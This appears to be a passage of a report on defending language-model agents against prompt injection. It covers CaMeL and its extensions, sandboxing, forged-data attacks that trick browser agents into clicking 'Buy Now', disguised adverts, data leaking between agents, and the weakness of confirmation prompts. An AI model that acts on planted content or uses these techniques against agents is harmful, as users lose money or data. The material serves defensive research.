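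Human attackers sometimes faced a steeper increase in the attempts needed per success. In one AgentDojo scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so the average rose from nine attempts per success to about 250. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, however, the success rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. Participants differed in skill and effort, so these rates are rough.

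*Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days of computing on two A100s (data-centre graphics chips), at about 16 images per chip per day. That rate makes large-scale testing slow for researchers, but an attacker who needs only one picture could make it in about an hour and a half on one chip. This is less than the eight to ten hours that Fu and colleagues needed in 2023 for each picture that triggered a tool call, with no purifier in use.

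Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not increase robustness if it only slows an attack down, for example from one second to ten. Nasr and colleagues also would not call a defence secure if a day on a GPU cluster could defeat it, but they consider guard models useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Their position seems more sensible for an operator, who has to deal with careless attackers as well as determined ones.

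The extra queries are less of a deterrent when the attack can be reused. Needing thirty times as many might discourage someone who wants one person's calendar, but it matters little to someone who can place the finished text or picture where thousands of agents will read it, because that attacker only has to search for a working attack once.

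## Limits on what a misled agent may do

A persistent attacker can usually find an input that misleads a model, so operators also need defences that limit the damage when this happens. These defences restrict which tool calls the surrounding software will carry out, whatever the model writes.

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read the mailbox but not to send or delete anything. An allowlist names the permitted tools, recipients or websites, and the system blocks all others. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that holds only the files and connections needed for the task. The agents that copied a user's private key in Liu and colleagues' experiment could not have done so in a sandbox that did not contain the key.

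Researchers also use the term "agent sandboxing" for software that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent, one such system from 2025, can restrict the arguments passed to a tool as well as which tools an agent may call, so a rule could allow payments only to certain accounts. Such rules take a lot of work to write and maintain, because agents use so many tools. Choi, Kim and colleagues wrote in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) that they knew of no practical way to generate detailed rules automatically with high accuracy.

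*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. It proposes designs for agents with narrower abilities, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. A plan-then-execute agent comes close to this by listing its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted input, and then following the list. In a dual-model design, one model plans and another reads the untrusted material.

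### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, which adds checks on data to the dual-model design. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to read three suppliers' quotes that arrived as attachments this morning, pick the cheapest that meets the delivery date, and forward it to Dana in purchasing. One of the attachments is hostile. Based on the description of CaMeL by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the system would handle the request as follows:

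1. Planning: a privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the attachments, has them compared and forwards the best quote to Dana.
2. Reading: when the program needs information from an attachment, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model reads the quotes and returns a value in a fixed format, such as the number of the best quote.
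3. Labelling: the interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, stores each value with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others.
4. Checking: before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of ordinary code that looks at the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user for confirmation.

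The privileged model never receives the attachment, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs and what goes into a tool call's arguments. The policies are meant to catch dangerous arguments.

The guarantee doesn't help if the program itself lets a document choose the actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, which in effect authorised whoever wrote the file. In two trials without policies, the planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file asked for, and the attack succeeded. CaMeL's evaluation had a similar case, which its designers excluded from the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

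### One attachment and three kinds of call

The attacker could use the hostile attachment to try to cause any of the three kinds of unauthorised tool call. Assume the operator permits only tools for reading and sending email, and requires every recipient's address to come from the user or the company's address book. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar example of a rule that forbids sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient.

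| What the attachment tries to cause | List of permitted tools | Rule on recipients | CaMeL's fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell command | Stops it | Doesn't apply | Stops it |
| An email with the other quotes to the attacker | Lets it through | Stops it | Stops it |
| The wrong quote forwarded to Dana | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The tool list alone stops the shell command, which CaMeL's program wouldn't contain anyway. The recipient rule stops the theft of the other quotes, because the attacker's address came from the attachment. CaMeL's program also has only one sending step, with Dana as the recipient. But if the user had asked the assistant to reply to the contact address printed in a quote, that address would also come from untrusted data, and the rule would block the legitimate reply unless the user confirmed it.

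In the third case, the attachment makes the quarantined model return the number of the attacker's own, more expensive quote. The attacker could do this with misleading text or with a scanned page whose pixels they had optimised. The program runs as written, the tool is permitted, and Dana is allowed to receive any of the quotes, so every check on the type of action passes. WebGuard, which rates the risk of an agent's actions, left WebMirage's success rate unchanged for much the same reason.

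A stricter policy could refuse to forward anything chosen using untrusted data. This would also block the user's task, which is to choose between three untrusted quotes based on their contents. A better program would have the quarantined model read each quote separately and return its price and delivery date, then compare the results with ordinary code. The hostile attachment could then misstate only its own price or date. This works for comparing numbers, but not for choosing between product photographs.

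### Forged data and disguised buttons

Choi and colleagues exploited this weakness with text alone, in an attack they call agent data injection. An agent's input mixes facts supplied by its own software, such as an email's sender or a button's number, with text written by strangers. Punctuation and tags separate the two. Ordinary software parses these marks strictly, but a language model may accept a rough imitation. An attacker can therefore write text that the model mistakes for a separate entry with a genuine sender or button number.

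In one demonstration, a product review imitated the entry for a "Read More" button but gave it the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to click "Read More" and clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

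A forged-data attack doesn't need the model to follow the attacker's instructions, because the model carries on with the user's task using false data. Choi and colleagues compared 108 of these attacks with 935 ordinary prompt injections on a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo. With no added defence, 49.1% of the forged-data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the ordinary injections. The table shows how some of the defences performed against forged data.

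| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Without policies, CaMeL let 25.0% of the attacks through, because the quarantined model extracted false values that the program then used. With its normal policies, it still let 23.1% through. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value. IsolateGPT, a plan-then-execute system, let 40.7% through.

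Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. Suppose a program messages one of two trusted colleagues, depending on whether an attachment is marked urgent. Strict mode treats the recipient as untrusted because the attachment determines which address the program uses, even though neither address comes from the attachment. This stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before. Choi and colleagues had also added rules about untrusted data in the agent's final answer, which may account for some of the drop in completed tasks.

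A similar problem arises when an agent operates a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so it writes a program with branches for expected situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined vision model identifies the situation from the screen and supplies the coordinates for clicks. Policies are hard to write here because a click at given coordinates could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is there.

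Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already contained a step to find and dismiss such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In a second attack, they optimised the pixels of an advertising banner so that the vision model returned misleading coordinates with a plausible explanation. A check by an independent model didn't catch this, even when they tuned it to accept many false alarms. Separating planning from reading therefore stops an evasion attacker from adding actions, but not from influencing which planned actions the agent takes.

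### What the guarantee costs and where it fails

How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on whether its policies are on. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to finalise the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that one is needed.

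*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that with CaMeL's policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The drop is consistent with the loss of 50 percentage points that Choi and colleagues measured in strict mode, although the benchmarks and models differ. Stronger models will probably write better programs, but they can't complete a task that a policy forbids.

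Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of performance for computer-use agents. They tested the protected agent on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. It completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The higher figure assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt and that the failed ones do no harm, which is a poor assumption for an agent that sends email or makes payments.

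The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A planted instruction in the applicant database had no effect on the agent that read it. But the coordinating agent included the database contents in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outside address.

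Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0% result is weak evidence because the attacks didn't adapt to the defence, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection. The design is a stronger reason to trust the defence, although they acknowledge that the interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

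CaMeLoT, another extension, checks the program before it runs. It maps the program's possible paths and tests them against rules that can cover the whole task, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of the path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. Checking first avoids wasting model calls on a plan that would fail at its last step. But the check covers only the order of actions and the sources of data, so it can't verify that the quarantined model will choose the right quote.

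### Whether confirmation helps

A user who knows what they asked for might notice a wrong choice that automatic checks miss, but only if they have accurate information about the action. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the approval prompts didn't provide it. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking an element, but its prompt didn't identify the element or give a reason for the click.

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI asked the user before running commands and showed the model's reasoning, but that reasoning relied on the forged data. In one attack, a stranger's comment on a software project appeared to come from its maintainer. The user had asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, so the attacker's command looked like the right one to approve. A separate tool meant to detect misaligned actions referred 14 of the 108 AgentDojo attacks to a human reviewer, but identified the real problem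 in only one. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but his team hadn't heard of any fix.

A more informative prompt could have prevented the unwanted purchase. The web agent's software keeps its own record of which number belongs to which button, and the forged review can't change it. If ordinary code wrote the prompt from this record, the prompt would show that the agent was about to click "Buy Now", and a user who had asked for a summary would have a clear reason to refuse. Choi and colleagues didn't test this kind of prompt.

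The other recent study on confirmation, *Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, August 2026), measured how often agents asked for it and what happened next. It tested attacks that add a small, plausible step to a task. For example, a user asks the agent to install some software with help from an online discussion, and a planted post lists an unrelated package as a requirement. The agent could ask a simulated user, a language model instructed to act as a novice, a yes-or-no question. The table gives results for four models on copies of two websites. The study counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to carry out the added step, even if it didn't finish.

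| Model and site | Attack success without confirmation | Attack success with confirmation | Agent asked | Simulated user approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Reddit | 21.2% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1, OwnCloud | 42.4% | 50.0% | 72.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Reddit | 48.5% | 51.5% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, OwnCloud | 66.7% | 72.7% | 63.6% | 76.5% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo, Reddit | 42.4% | 51.5% | 57.6% | 78.3% |
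| GLM-5V-Turbo, OwnCloud | 78.8% | 87.9% | 57.6% | 73.5% |
| MiniMax-M3, Reddit | 45.5% | 48.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| MiniMax-M3, OwnCloud | 63.6% | 66.7% | 60.6% | 74.4% |

On average, the agents asked for confirmation in about 61% of cases, and the simulated user approved about 74% of the requests. Even if every refusal stopped an attack, confirmation would prevent only about 16% of attacks (0.61 × 0.26). But attacks succeeded more often with confirmation than without it in all eight combinations, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that confirmation amplifies these attacks because a "yes" makes the agent more willing to carry out the added step.

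The evidence for amplification is weaker than the evidence that users approve too readily. Judging by the percentages, each combination had about 33 cases, so the smallest increases, of about three points, amount to a single case. The researchers also chose combinations in which attacks had succeeded relatively rarely. If chance had lowered some of those first results, a retest would tend to give higher ones even without confirmation. The approval rate has some support from a very small sample of real people, three non-experts who saw the same questions and approved 77.1%, 68.5% and 74.3% of them.

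These attacks were designed to look harmless, so the results don't show that users would approve a large bank transfer as easily. Zhang and colleagues expect confirmation to work against obvious harm, such as deleting a database.

In that experiment, the agent decided when to ask the user, and a misled model may not ask. If the software asked before every action, the model couldn't skip the question, but the user would have to answer many more prompts. The programs that Foerster and colleagues' planner wrote for computer tasks contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program was fallback steps that didn't run. That leaves about 20 calls per task, and some of those only look at the screen.

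The usual objection to approval prompts is approval fatigue, where people stop reading the prompts when they see too many. Neither study measured whether approval rates rose with the number of prompts, so neither shows how many a user can handle. People can also turn the prompts off, sometimes without realising it, as with the Zapier configuration for Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* a flaw that let another browser extension fake the user's click and start one of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks. In its "Act without asking" mode, the assistant could then read the user's email without showing a prompt.

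CaMeL's design allows the user to approve the whole program once, before it starts. That reduces the number of prompts, but Foerster and colleagues' programs averaged 213 lines of code, which few users would read. The user would also be approving the program before the quarantined model had chosen a quote.

It is more practical for the software to require confirmation only for actions such as sending, paying, deleting and installing, and to build the confirmation prompt from its own records. The email assistant's user would see one prompt before the message goes to Dana, showing the chosen attachment alongside the other two. The user could then catch the wrong choice, but only by comparing the quotes, which is the work they had asked the assistant to do. Choi and colleagues make the same point about code review, where a developer who rechecks the changes by hand could detect the attack but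 would lose the benefit of using an agent.
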